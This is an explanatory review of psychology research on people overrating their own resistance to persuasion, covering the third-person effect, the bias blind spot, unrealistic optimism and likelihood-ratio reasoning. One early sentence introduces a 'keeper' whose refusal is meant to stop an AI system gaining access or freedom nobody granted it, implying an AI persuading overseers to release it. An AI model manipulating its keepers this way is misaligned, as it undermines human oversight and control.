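# Overconfidence in one's own resistance to persuasion and manipulation

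## What a claim of resistance says and how it can be tested

People who hear about a fraud, an advertising trick or a propaganda campaign often say that it would not work on them. This is a prediction about their own behaviour, and it may be right. Psychologists, economists and communication researchers have studied such beliefs for decades, often by asking people to compare themselves with others. Most respondents in these surveys rate themselves as harder to influence than the people around them. It is harder than it looks to establish which of them, if any, are mistaken.

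Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or action through communication. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, give everyday examples, such as a manager asking an employee to work at the weekend or a doctor encouraging patients to take their medicines. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. Yielding to persuasion is often sensible, as when a patient hears the doctor's reasons and takes the medicine. Albarracín and Karan (2022), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, include the wish to hold correct information among the motives for changing one's mind. People who boast that nobody can sway them presumably mean that nobody can manipulate them.

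A claim of resistance is a person's statement that a given kind of persuasion would not move them. The same person may be right about lottery emails and wrong about a phone call from someone posing as their bank. Some claims affect only the speaker, but other people rely on the claims of a keeper, a person whose refusal is meant to stop an AI system from gaining access or freedom that nobody has granted it. A claim of resistance can be a prediction, a way of resisting, or both. Fransen and colleagues describe a strategy called self-assertion, in which people fend off a message by reminding themselves that nothing can change their attitudes.

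### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect is the self-other gap, the difference between how susceptible people rate others and how susceptible they rate themselves. Measuring it takes only a questionnaire. The gap underlies the third-person effect, the tendency to expect a message to influence others more than oneself and to act on that expectation, and the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases in other people's judgment more than in one's own. The answers can show that a group's ratings are inconsistent with one another, but not how many respondents would have yielded to a fraudster or an advertisement, because the questionnaire exposes them to neither.

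A prediction gap is the difference between what people say they would do under pressure and what comparable people do. Researchers describe a situation to one group and ask what they would do, then put another group in that situation and record what they do. If nearly everyone in the first group expects to refuse but only half of the second group refuses, the first group badly overestimated its own resistance, whatever its members thought of anyone else. This inference requires that the two groups be alike and the description be fair. A written account leaves out the tone of voice and the awkwardness of saying no, and people may mispredict for that reason. Some of those who expected to refuse would have done so, but researchers cannot tell which ones from this design.

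To test whether more confident people resist persuasion better, researchers record how resistant each participant claims to be, expose everyone to the same message, and correlate the claims with how much each participant's attitudes change. A correlation near zero means that stated confidence does not help predict which participants change more. Albarracín and Karan even describe a study in which people who trusted their ability to defend their attitudes changed them more than others did.

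A correlation between confidence and measured resistance does not show whether people overestimate their resistance. If every participant overestimated it by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect even though all of them were wrong. The correlation also tends to shrink when nearly everyone reports the same confidence, because there is little variation to relate to resistance. The measurement of resistance also has a weakness, which Fransen and colleagues show by distinguishing outcome resistance, the absence of attitude change, from motivated resistance, in which a person tries not to change. A participant who is unmoved by a weak message has shown very little about how they would respond to a strong one.

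### What a self-other gap can prove

The gap for persuasion is part of a wider pattern that psychologists call unrealistic optimism. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Weinstein asked 258 college students how their own chances of 42 events differed from those of their classmates. On average, they rated their chances as above average for good events, such as owning a home, and below average for bad ones, such as lung cancer or a heart attack before the age of 40. Far larger studies have since found the same pattern. In *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, a survey of some 8,700 people about COVID-19, respondents were optimistic about their own risk of infection relative to other people's by 0.80 of a standard deviation. For the severity of the illness, over which they felt much less control, the figure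 was 0.35. If persuasion follows the same pattern, people who think resisting it is a matter of willpower, and so within their control, would show a large gap.

Weinstein's method relies on the fact that all students' risks must average out to the average risk. Any one student may be at more or less risk than the average student, but a group whose answers lean to one side must contain errors. However, "average" can refer to two different things. One is the mean, the total divided by the number of people, which a few extreme cases can pull far from where most people are. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, imagine ten people who take a test: one scores 0 and nine score 50. The mean is 45, so nine of the ten have beaten it. Road accidents are lopsided in the same way, since most drivers have none in a given year or two. Elvik, in *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the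 average driver?* (2013), gives data sets in which about 70% to 90% of drivers are safer than the mean.

If a few people account for most of the money lost to fraud, nearly everyone would be right to say they lose less than the mean. But at most half of a group can lose less than the median, which is the loss of the person in the middle.

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argued that statistical effects of this sort can make unbiased answers look optimistic. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrated this with imaginary people who know their own future. About 6% of people in the United Kingdom get lung cancer. On the usual scale, which runs from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely), the 6% who know they will fall ill circle +3. The other 94% know they will not, and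 cautiously circle −1. The mean answer is 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism although every answer is correct. For the mean to be zero, the 6% would have to circle a number almost 16 times as far from zero as the others' −1, but the scale stops at +3. Harris and colleagues found no optimism in five studies designed to control for such effects.

Their criticism applies directly to questions about serious fraud, which also happens to few people. It applies less to advertising, if advertising moves most people a little. Even for rare events, the skew of the distribution doesn't explain everything. Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, removed that problem by having students compare themselves with the median student. The students still rated themselves as less likely to experience rare events and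 more likely to experience common ones, and the answers leaned that way for 35 of the 36 events. The pattern appeared for good and bad events alike, so wishful thinking cannot be the main explanation. Kruger and Burrus think that people consider their own chances and forget to give the same consideration to everyone else's. Someone who says "I would never fall for that" may be reasoning correctly that hardly anybody does, but overlooking that other people are just as unlikely to fall for it.

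Comparisons with the median can at least show that some claims are false. In a survey that Svenson published in 1981, 77% of Swedish participants placed themselves among the safer half of drivers. Koppel and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated his study with 1,203 people and again found that a majority rated themselves above the median. Some of those people must be wrong, but Benoît and Dubra use a model to show that they need not be unreasonable.

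Suppose there are 150 drivers, 50 each of high, medium and low skill, and none of them knows their own skill level at the start. Over one year, the highly skilled drivers never cause an accident, the medium-skilled drivers cause one with a probability of 2/5, and the low-skilled drivers with a probability of 4/5. At the end of the year, 90 drivers have a clean record, of whom 50 are highly skilled, 30 medium-skilled and 10 low-skilled. Each of the 90 can work out that they are probably highly skilled (the chance is 50 in 90, or 5/9), so 60% of the 150 drivers report being better than average. Forty of those reports are false, even though all 90 drivers used the available evidence correctly.

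On these grounds, Benoît and Dubra (2011) concluded in *Apparent Overconfidence* that better-than-average answers alone cannot demonstrate overconfidence, though they did not conclude that people judge themselves well. In two later experiments with easy quizzes, reported by Benoît, Dubra and Moore in *Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?*, participants placed themselves higher than this reasoning could justify, at least if they cared only about money. The model also gives drivers more justification for rating themselves highly than it would give targets of persuasion. A driver knows about a collision, but a person swayed by an advertisement may never find out, so a clean record is weaker evidence of resistance than of safe driving.

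The same drivers show why it helps to ask for estimates instead of ranks. If they had stated their own chance of an accident as a number, the 90 with clean records would have said 22% and the other 60 would have said 67%. Those answers average 40%, which is the true rate. Similarly, when people rate themselves and the average member of their group separately on one scale, the two sets of ratings should have the same average if they are accurate. Suppose instead that a group rates its own susceptibility to advertising at 3 out of 10 on average and the average member's at 5. If the self-ratings are right, the true average is 3 and the members have overrated everybody else. If they are right about others, they have underrated themselves by two points. The gap would be the same size in either case, or if both errors were present.

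People may also overestimate others' risk, especially for rare misfortunes. Harris and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how often rare events happen, because a guess about a very small probability has more room to be too high than too low. A respondent who has read a great deal about romance scams could judge his own risk accurately but overestimate his neighbours'. It is usually unclear whether a particular respondent has underestimated his own risk or overestimated other people's because, as *The effect of target group size on risk judgments and unrealistic optimism* notes, researchers have seldom measured that individual's actual risk.

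### How much one person's claim is worth

A listener who hears a claim of resistance has a narrower problem than a researcher with a thousand questionnaires. The speaker would either resist or yield, and the listener wants to know how far the claim should shift the odds. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often people who would resist make the claim than people who would yield:

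likelihood ratio = P(claim | would resist) ÷ P(claim | would yield)

The expression P(claim | would resist) stands for the probability that a person makes the claim, given that he or she would in fact resist. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of resistance before the listener hears the claim, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

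In a hypothetical group of 200 people about to face the same sales pitch, 100 would resist it and 100 would yield, so the prior odds are even. Beforehand, 97% of the resisters and 95% of the yielders say that the pitch would not work on them. The ratio of these rates is 0.97 ÷ 0.95, or 1.02. The claim is therefore almost useless as evidence, since it raises the probability that the person would resist from 50% to only 50.5%. By comparison, the ratio of 4 that Harris and colleagues used in their simulations of people learning about their own risk from a test result would raise the probability from 50% to 80%.

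In this example, an admission of doubt is more informative than a claim of resistance. Of the eight people who decline to say they would resist, three resist and five yield, so a person who admits doubt has a 37.5% chance of resisting.

A claim of resistance can be true even when the ratio is close to 1. Almost everyone may be able to resist a misspelled email about a lottery prize. If so, almost everyone who claims to resist it is right, but the listener already knew that from the prior odds.

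To estimate the ratio, a researcher needs records of what each person claimed and then did. A prediction gap doesn't provide those records, but it can set an upper limit on the ratio. Suppose a researcher knew only that 192 of the 200 people made the claim and that half of a comparable group held out. Even if all 100 resisters were among the 192, the other 92 would have yielded, so the ratio could not exceed 100 ÷ 92, or about 1.09. A self-other gap, however wide, sets no upper limit because nobody has counted how many people yield.

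## Media audiences who think others are swayed more

Communication researchers have measured the self-other gap hundreds of times, mostly by asking people about news, advertising and entertainment. This work goes back to Davison's *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), which named the third-person effect and divided it into a perceptual part, the expectation that a message will sway others more than oneself, and a behavioural part, what people do because of that expectation. A message can have consequences even if it persuades nobody, because people respond to the effect they imagine it having on others. Davison thought this might help explain the fear of heretical propaganda. For example, a censor can feel unmoved by a pamphlet and still want to keep it from the public.

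In a passage that Monck reproduces in *The Third Person Effect*, Davison described two American opinion surveys from 1945. In both, nearly four in five respondents said the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes toward Jews in the United States. In one, over half said they expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse. Both answers could be right, because about one respondent in five did not say their attitudes were unchanged, and those who expected other people to change may have been thinking of that fifth.

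Davison's own evidence was four informal surveys of 25 to 35 people each, which he presented as small experiments. Samples this small can suggest an idea but give little information about how common the pattern is. If half of 30 randomly chosen people give a certain answer, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

Later surveys gave stronger evidence that the pattern exists. *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects* (Tiedge et al., 1991) reported that almost 90% of respondents in two midwestern American cities thought the mass media had less effect on them than on other people. If they were comparing themselves with the median person in their city, about 40% of all respondents must have been wrong. But they may have been thinking of a few very impressionable people, or of television viewers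 in general. More educated respondents gave higher estimates of the media's effect on others, but their estimates of its effect on themselves differed less from those of other respondents.

### The size of the gap

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The one that Paul, Salwen and Dupagne published in 2000 covered 32 published and unpublished studies with 121 effect sizes, and arrived at an overall r of .50. Here r expresses how strongly a rating of influence depends on whether respondents are rating themselves or others. It would be 0 if the two sets of ratings had the same average, and 1 if knowing who was being rated were enough to predict every rating exactly. A standard formula converts it into a distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

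d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) = 1 ÷ 0.866 ≈ 1.15

A gap of 1.15 standard deviations is large for survey research. If the ratings follow a bell curve, it means the average rating of others is higher than nearly nine in ten self-ratings.

Sun, Pan and Shen (2008), in *Understanding the third-person perception*, analysed 372 effect sizes from 106 studies in 60 papers and again found a robust gap. A single study often yields several effect sizes, for instance because it covers more than one message or group of others. These effect sizes come from the same respondents and tend to be similar, so treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. Sun and colleagues used multilevel models to account for this. They included only published studies, so their estimate may be too high if journals preferred papers that found a clear gap.

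Both teams also looked for moderators, which are study features associated with a wider or narrower gap. Paul and colleagues tested eight and found that three mattered: the sampling method, the type of respondent, and the type of message. The gap was wider in convenience samples than in random ones, and wider among college students than among other respondents. An average that relies heavily on student samples therefore probably overstates the gap in the general public. Paul and colleagues suggested that the gap may be wider among students because they think they are smarter than other people.

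The two meta-analyses disagree about message desirability, or whether being influenced by the message would be a good thing. It made no significant difference in the 2000 analysis, but Sun and colleagues found it to be the most important moderator. Their analysis included three times as many effect sizes, and experiments that directly vary desirability support their finding.

None of these effect sizes compares a rating with a measured change of attitude, so they leave open whether people misjudge others or themselves.

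### Messages that people are glad to accept

Henriksen and Flora tested the role of message desirability with children in 1999. In a survey of 571 seventh-grade students, the children thought cigarette advertisements influenced others more than themselves, and the gap was wider when they compared themselves with their peers than with their best friends. In a second study, 666 children from grades 4, 6 and 8 watched a ten-minute video of either cigarette advertisements or anti-smoking advertisements. The children believed cigarette advertisements influenced others more than themselves, whichever video they had watched. They said anti-smoking advertisements influenced them more than others.

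The children claimed to resist the bad influence and welcome the good one, which is how someone wanting to look better than their peers would answer. If they had simply thought of themselves as hard to influence, they would have claimed to resist both kinds of advertisement. Henriksen and Flora took the children's answers as support for a superiority bias, the tendency to see oneself as better than others, or better off.

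*Reducing the Bias*, by Müller and Scherr, describes a German experiment with 431 adults in which the reversal came mostly from how people rated the influence on themselves. The experiment used two invented newspaper-style interviews about using artificial tanning to prepare the skin for the sun. In one, a renowned cancer researcher warned against it. In the other, a tanning lobbyist recommended it, and the interviewer occasionally challenged him. On a scale from 1 (no influence) to 7 (very strong influence), people who read the researcher's interview without special instructions rated its influence on themselves at 4.68 and on the general population at 3.83. Those who read the lobbyist's interview gave 1.65 for themselves and 4.09 for the general population.

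These figures could reflect self-flattery or good judgement. Participants rated the lobbyist's credibility at 2.12 out of 7 and the researcher's at 5.27, and both interviews came with a box summarising the evidence that tanning raises the risk of cancer. Readers had good reason to dismiss the lobbyist, so 1.65 may have been an accurate report. But good judgement does not explain why the same readers expected the general population to be influenced about as much by the lobbyist as by the researcher, as if other people would not notice the difference in credibility.

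Müller and Scherr asked some participants to read the interview from the perspective of other readers. This raised the self-rating for the lobbyist's interview from 1.65 to 2.34 and left the rating for others roughly unchanged. The researchers regard the narrower gap as more realistic, but concede that it is almost impossible to tell which rating is closer to the truth without knowing how much the message actually influenced readers.

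Self-flattery alone does not easily explain other findings. In a random sample of 1,107 college students, the third-person gap and unrealistic optimism about risks were both robust but unrelated. If a single wish to feel superior produced both, students who showed more of one should also have shown more of the other. *Age and third person perception in response to positive product advertisements* (2007) reports that adults thought an advertisement aimed at adults influenced them less than other adults, but no less than it influenced children and adolescents. If they had only wanted to feel superior, they would have claimed to be less influenced than the younger groups too, so they seem to have considered whom the advertisement was meant for.

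The evidence for social distance as an explanation is similarly mixed. In *Rethinking the Target Corollary*, Meirick (2005) confirmed that respondents thought cigarette advertisements affected the public more than their friends. However, how distant a respondent felt from a particular group was generally a poor predictor of how much they thought the advertisements affected that group. The public also differs from one's friends in many other ways. For example, it includes more smokers and more people who see the advertisements, and a respondent who allowed for that would be reasoning quite well.

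### Comparing the ratings with measured change

Davison had already wondered whether people underestimate the effects on themselves rather than overestimate the effects on others. To find out, researchers have to measure how much a message changes people's attitudes and compare that change with people's estimates of it.

Early studies gave contradictory answers about whether people estimate the media's influence more accurately for themselves or for others. In 1991, Gunther showed one group a negative newspaper article about an American police chief and compared their attitudes towards the chief with those of a control group who had not read it. He also asked respondents how much the article had changed, or would change, their own attitudes and those of others. Their estimates for themselves were closer to the measured change than their estimates for others, and Gunther and Thorson found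 the same for commercials in 1992. But in a similar experiment on defamatory news in 1988, Cohen and colleagues had found that the estimates for others were more accurate.

Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves*, pointed out a flaw in this method. Gunther measured attitudes on a scale from −9 (negative) to +9 (positive), and perceived change on a different scale of the same length with "no change" in the middle. A reader who answers "+2" on the change scale does not necessarily mean that their attitude moved two points on the attitude scale, so subtracting one number from the other has no clear meaning.

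The researchers used the same statements to assess both perceived and measured change. In Study 1, 80 psychology students in New Zealand rated their agreement with six statements about gun control, from 1 to 7, and guessed how their classmates would answer. A week later, 65 of them read a text from a pro-gun website and filled in the scale four more times, for their own attitude now and before reading, and for their classmates' attitude now and before reading. Perceived change was the difference between the present and recalled attitudes, and measured change was the difference between a student's own present attitude and their answer from a week earlier.

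In Study 2, 87 students answered questions about fossil fuels and global warming. Douglas and Sutton randomly assigned some to read a text defending fossil fuels and the rest to read nothing. They measured change as the difference between the two groups' attitudes. Study 3 used the same design with 92 friends and relatives of students, but the text argued against fossil fuels. The changes, in points on the seven-point scale, were as follows.

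| Study | Position of the text | Measured change | Change people saw in themselves | Change people saw in others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Against gun control | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 2 | For fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 3 | Against fossil fuels | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

In all three of Douglas and Sutton's studies, people underestimated how much they themselves had changed, but their estimates of how much others had changed did not differ significantly from the measured change. Since participants and "others" came from the same group, the average change measured in participants is also the best estimate of the average change among others. Douglas and Sutton concluded that the error lies mainly in people's view of themselves.

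The evidence for that conclusion is weaker in Studies 2 and 3 than it looks. The underestimate is the measured change minus the change people saw in themselves. Written out, the present attitude cancels:

(present − control) − (present − recalled) = recalled − control

The attitudes readers recalled did not differ significantly from the control group's in either study. In Study 2 the two averages were 2.24 and 1.91, and when Douglas and Sutton compared them directly, the difference fell just short of statistical significance, even on a one-sided test. In Study 3 the averages were 5.85 and 5.63. The clear underestimates they reported for these studies seem to come from a test that treated the control group's average as exact, although it was an estimate from a few dozen people.

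Study 1 avoids this problem because it measured the same students twice, and the error in their recall was statistically clear. But it had no control group, so something other than the text may have caused part of the change over the week. Students also had to recall their attitude "before reading the material", which some may have taken to mean just before reading rather than a week earlier. Anyone whose views had shifted during the week, perhaps because the first questionnaire had made them think about the topic, could then have answered correctly. Douglas and Sutton acknowledged this and placed more confidence in Study 2. The three results point in the same direction, which lends them some support, but each has a weakness that the others only partly address.

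Study 3 also did not reproduce the reversal that Henriksen and Flora found. People who read the environmental text still thought it influenced others more, even though many of them would presumably have been happy to admit that it persuaded them. This may be because they already agreed with it. The control group averaged 5.63 out of 7, and participants believed that others were less opposed to fossil fuels than they were, so others had more room to change their minds. Douglas and Sutton cite earlier work by Duck and colleagues on AIDS advertisements, in which the gap reversed only for advertisements that people considered high quality. People may admit that a message influenced them if they think well of it and did not already agree with it.

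Douglas and Sutton also asked the standard third-person questions directly: how much would a message influence you, and how much would it influence others? The gap between those answers should have matched the gap on the attitude scales, since both are meant to measure the same belief, but the correlation was −.06 in Study 1, .40 in Study 2 and .05 in Study 3. In Studies 1 and 3, people who said outright that others would be influenced more were no more likely to report a larger change in others on the scales. This matters when judging an individual's claim, because the direct question may measure a general opinion about other people's gullibility more than any estimate of change.

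Study 1 followed each student from one week to the next, so Douglas and Sutton could have tested whether the students who claimed to be least influenced had changed least. They did not report that comparison, so their work leaves the likelihood ratio for such claims unknown.

### Changes that people do not remember

The averages from Study 1 suggest how people can change their minds without noticing. The students' average agreement with the pro-gun position rose from 2.67 to 3.11 after reading, a change of 0.44. When asked what they had thought before reading, they gave answers that averaged 3.04, which implies a change of only 0.07.

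Memory distorted their picture of their classmates in the opposite direction. They rated their classmates' attitude at 3.75 in the first week and 3.79 after reading, almost no change. But after reading, they recalled their classmates' earlier attitude as 3.46, so they thought the text had moved their classmates by a third of a point. The drop from 3.75 to 3.46 narrowly missed statistical significance. Their accuracy about others in this study owed a good deal to luck, because a faulty memory happened to produce a figure close to the true one. In Study 2, readers did not show this distortion and recalled their classmates' earlier attitude at the same level as the control group's estimate.

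Bem and McConnell proposed in 1970 that people do not experience changes in their attitudes as changes. They ran a forced-compliance experiment, in which researchers induce participants to argue for a position they do not hold. Arguing for the position often brings participants' attitudes closer to it. The attitudes that participants recalled having beforehand correlated highly with the attitudes they held at the end. On their account, people asked about a past opinion consult their present one and assume that it has always been the same.

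Later researchers offered another explanation, that the order of Bem and McConnell's questions encouraged participants to give matching answers. A participant who has just stated an opinion may not want to seem fickle. The same concern applies to Douglas and Sutton, who collected present and recalled attitudes in one sitting, although they varied the order of the questions.

PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* (2007) describes a similar effect in an experiment where a group discussion changed participants' opinions, in some cases reversing them completely. The participants said the discussion had not significantly changed their views and had, if anything, confirmed them. They misremembered their earlier opinions, sometimes dramatically. Control participants recalled theirs correctly, which rules out ordinary forgetting as the cause.

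If being persuaded changes people's memory of what they used to think, those who sincerely say that no advertisement or argument has ever moved them may have been persuaded without remembering it. They would also be prone to the introspection illusion, in which people who don't feel influenced take that as evidence that they weren't.

### Acting on the expected influence

These errors matter in practice if, as Davison hypothesised, people act on their beliefs about media influence. Several surveys have found that people who see a wider gap between the media's effects on others and on themselves are more likely to support censorship, for instance of pornography or violent rap lyrics. McLeod and colleagues argued in 1997 that such support would be poorly founded if it came from overestimating the effects on others. Douglas and Sutton replied that their own participants had judged those effects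 fairly accurately, so would-be censors may be realistic about the public while underestimating how much they are influenced themselves.

Participants were less accurate about where other people stood. The students in Study 1 placed their classmates more than a point closer to the pro-gun position than the class actually was. Someone who correctly predicts that a text will shift opinion by half a point will still overestimate the danger if they think opinion is already more extreme than it is.

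The gap may also discourage people from protecting themselves. *Third person effects of health news* (2008) describes a survey in which respondents expected news of avian flu to influence others more than themselves. Those who thought the news had influenced them were more likely to look for information about the disease and to seek out Tamiflu, an antiviral drug. Those with a wide gap were less likely to do so. Part of this follows from how the gap is calculated, which is by subtracting people's rating of the news's influence on themselves from their rating of its influence on others. If people who rate the influence on themselves highly take more precautions, people with wide gaps will tend to take fewer, whatever they believe about others.

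It is uncertain how well findings from single articles and short videos apply to current media. Perloff and Shen (2023), in *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It*, emphasise that the media and politics of the 2020s differ vastly from those Davison had in mind. Douglas and Sutton's students read one text once and missed a change of less than half a point on a seven-point scale. People who follow the same sources for years could accumulate many such changes, and the people around them, who often follow those sources too, may be unable to point them out.

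## People who see bias in others but not in themselves

Persuasion often works through biases in the listener's judgement. The halo effect, for instance, leads people to judge someone's other qualities more favourably because of one good quality, so an attractive speaker also seems eloquent. People who do not notice such biases in themselves will find it hard to tell when someone is exploiting those biases. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reported three studies in which people saw these biases much more readily in others than in themselves.

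### Students and airport travellers

The researchers first surveyed 24 students in a Stanford psychology course. A booklet described eight biases, such as taking credit for one's successes while blaming failures on circumstances, using neutral words like "tendency" instead of "bias". The students rated themselves as less susceptible than the average American to all eight. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly), their ratings averaged 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

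These students could have been right, because people at a selective university may well reason better than the average American. A year later, Pronin and colleagues asked 30 students on the same course to compare themselves with their classmates. On average, the students rated themselves 5.05 and the average classmate 5.85. The students and the classmates were the same people, so the two averages should have matched.

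The gap had shrunk from 1.44 points to 0.80 and was statistically clear for only four of the eight biases. Students may be less willing to look down on people they know. The new booklet also told students that psychologists attribute each tendency to "some people", rather than to "people" as in the earlier booklet, which put less pressure on them to call others biased.

The second booklet also included three failings that people usually notice in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long a task will take. Nervous speakers feel nervous, and people who plan badly eventually see that they have missed a deadline. The students rated themselves at 5.68 on these items and their classmates at 5.05, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If they had only wanted to look better than their classmates, they should also have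 claimed to procrastinate less, unless they weren't ashamed of procrastinating.

To find out whether awareness or shame mattered more, the researchers surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco International Airport. Six psychology students had already rated 16 biases for how aware people become of showing them and for how badly they reflect on a person. The travellers rated themselves about half a point less susceptible than the average traveller at the airport that day to the eight biases that people notice least in themselves (0.53 on a nine-point scale), but claimed practically no advantage on the other eight (0.04).

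Sorting the same biases by how bad they look gave almost the same result. The travellers claimed an advantage of 0.61 for the biases that look worse and none for the rest. The two ways of sorting overlapped so heavily that the researchers gave up trying to separate them statistically. They suggested that the two overlap because people who notice a failing try to get rid of it and, if they cannot, decide that everyone has it and that it is forgivable. This is plausible, but the travellers' answers fit simple self-flattery at least as well. Across the 16 biases, the advantage they claimed correlated more strongly with how bad a bias looked (.70) than with how rarely people notice it (.42, not statistically significant).

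A later experiment, which Pronin describes in her chapter of *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (edited by Zanna, 2009), did separate the two explanations. Students rated how much social influence had contributed to their own purchase of an iPod, then a fashionable music player, and to their classmates' purchases. The researchers told some students that such influence is good because shared experiences connect people, and told others that it is bad because it stops people thinking for themselves. Even students who had come to see the influence as good thought it had affected them less than their classmates, so the wish to look good cannot be the whole explanation.

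These surveys recorded respondents' opinions of themselves and others. They did not measure how biased the respondents were or what actually led them to buy an iPod, so they have the same limits as any comparison of self-ratings with ratings of others.

### Insisting on a flattering rating

In their next study, Pronin and colleagues had people show a bias and then asked them about it. They had 91 Stanford students compare themselves with other Stanford students on three good traits (dependability, objectivity and consideration for others) and three bad ones (snobbery, deceptiveness and selfishness). Averaged over the six traits, 79 of the 91 rated themselves better than average.

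On the next page, the students read that 70–80% of people rate themselves better than average on qualities they consider positive. The researchers then asked the students how they would score on the most accurate and objective measures available. Of the 79 students, 24% conceded that they would score less favourably than they had rated themselves. Another 63% said their ratings were accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest.

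Sixty of the 91 students stood by their "better than average" ratings or thought they deserved higher ones. If "better than average" means being in the better half, at most 46 students could have qualified, as the researchers point out in a note, so at least 14 of the 60 were wrong.

It is harder to show that any particular student was unreasonable. As many as 46 of the 79, or 58%, could have deserved a place in the better half. Like the drivers with clean records in Benoît and Dubra's model, a student who knew only this could still have thought that the rating was more likely right than wrong. The three possible answers also did not let students say "I am probably right, but not sure".

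Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, asked nearly the same question of a broader sample of 653 Canadian and American adults, who had just rated their own susceptibility to various biases. Of these, 58.3% said that objective measures would agree with their ratings. The rest split almost evenly between those who thought they had rated themselves too harshly (22.5%) and those who thought they had rated themselves too favorably (19.3%).

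In the last of the 2002 studies, the researchers produced a bias in the laboratory. Twenty pairs of strangers took a sham test of social intelligence, which involved matching photographs of people with their descriptions of themselves. The researchers randomly gave one member of each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 pairs, the high scorer considered the test more valid than the low scorer did. Members of these pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 out of 7) more than their own (3.57).

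Because the scores were random, they are the most likely reason the two groups disagreed about the test. The study therefore provides evidence of real bias, which the surveys lack. It does not show whose opinion the scores distorted more, since nobody rated the test without receiving a score. Most of the gap came from the high scorers, who rated the influence on their disappointed partners at 5.00 and on themselves at 3.67. They may have been partly right that their partners were influenced more, since they had rated the test's validity at 4.53, close to the middle of the scale, while the low scorers had rated it at only 2.13.

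### Judging oneself by thoughts and others by behaviour

People might see less bias in themselves because they look for it in their conscious thoughts, where it may not show. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross developed this idea, which became known as the introspection illusion, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004). An experiment published by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977 shows how the illusion could arise. College students watched an interview with an instructor who had an unfamiliar foreign accent. He was warm and likeable in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant, but they did not realise that his manner had affected their opinion of it. They even claimed the reverse, that his accent had made them like or dislike him.

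A student who wonders whether he judged the man's accent fairly will probably search his own thoughts. He remembers that the accent grated on him and that he meant to be fair. He finds no sign that the man's manner influenced him, so he concludes that it didn't. If he wonders the same about a classmate, he can't inspect her thoughts, so he considers what she did. She disliked the man and gave his accent a low rating, which looks like bias. He has judged the two of them by different standards, and only the one he applied to her could have revealed the bias.

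In the 2007 review *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin named another source of the blind spot, people's conviction that they see the world as it is. People with this conviction can easily explain disagreement by assuming that anyone who has the same facts but disagrees with them is distorting those facts.

Some of the best evidence for the introspection illusion comes from an experiment that changed how people interpreted their own feelings. Students at a selective American university read about a supposed plan to deduct 20% from the admission scores of applicants from the north-eastern United States. The plan was opposed by 91% of them, whether or not they came from the region. Pronin and her co-workers expected north-easterners to feel irritated by the plan and to treat their irritation as a sign of bias. They printed the materials on purple paper and told some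 students that others had found the colour annoying. North-easterners who heard this could blame the paper for their irritation, and they rated themselves as less biased than north-easterners who hadn't heard it. The remark made no difference to how students from elsewhere rated themselves.

The remark about the paper gave north-easterners no reason to judge the plan more fairly, but it made them think they had done so. The effect was only narrowly significant, so the study is worth repeating. Its advantage over the surveys is that it does not depend on how students rated other people.

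*Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (Pronin and Kugler, 2007) describes experiments on the kind of evidence people consider. In one, every test-taker received a poor score on the sham test of social intelligence. They thought aloud about how valid the test was, rated its validity, and then judged whether their score had biased that rating. Observers saw each test-taker's score and rating, and half also heard a recording of the test-taker's thoughts.

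Observers saw more bias in the test-takers than the test-takers saw in themselves. The more harshly someone had rated the test, the more biased the observers thought that person was (a correlation of .48). The test-takers' judgements of their own bias were only weakly related to how harshly they had rated the test (.17, not statistically significant). In a similar experiment on flattering self-ratings, the correlations were .34 for observers and .09 for the people who had rated themselves.

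Pronin and Kugler took this to mean that people disregard their own behaviour, but the samples were too small to establish that. With 27 test-takers, a correlation of .17 is compatible with a true value between about −.2 and .5, which includes the observers' .48. The evidence that observers relied on behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that test-takers ignored it.

Observers who heard recordings of the test-takers' thoughts saw as much bias as observers who did not. Only three of the 27 test-takers had said anything to suggest that they might be biased, so an observer who took the recordings at face value would have judged most of them unbiased. The researchers asked new groups of observers whether the recorded thoughts seemed genuine, and the large majority said yes. Observers apparently thought that people could report their thoughts honestly and still be biased. If they had applied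 the same reasoning to themselves, they would have put less trust in their own sense of fairness.

People also seem to define bias differently for themselves than for others. Pronin and Kugler described a roulette wheel that had landed on red four times in a row and asked what it would mean for a gambler to be biased. Participants could choose a thought (believing black must be due) or an action (placing an unusually large bet on black). When the gambler was "you", 68% chose the thought, compared with 42% when the gambler was someone called Linda.

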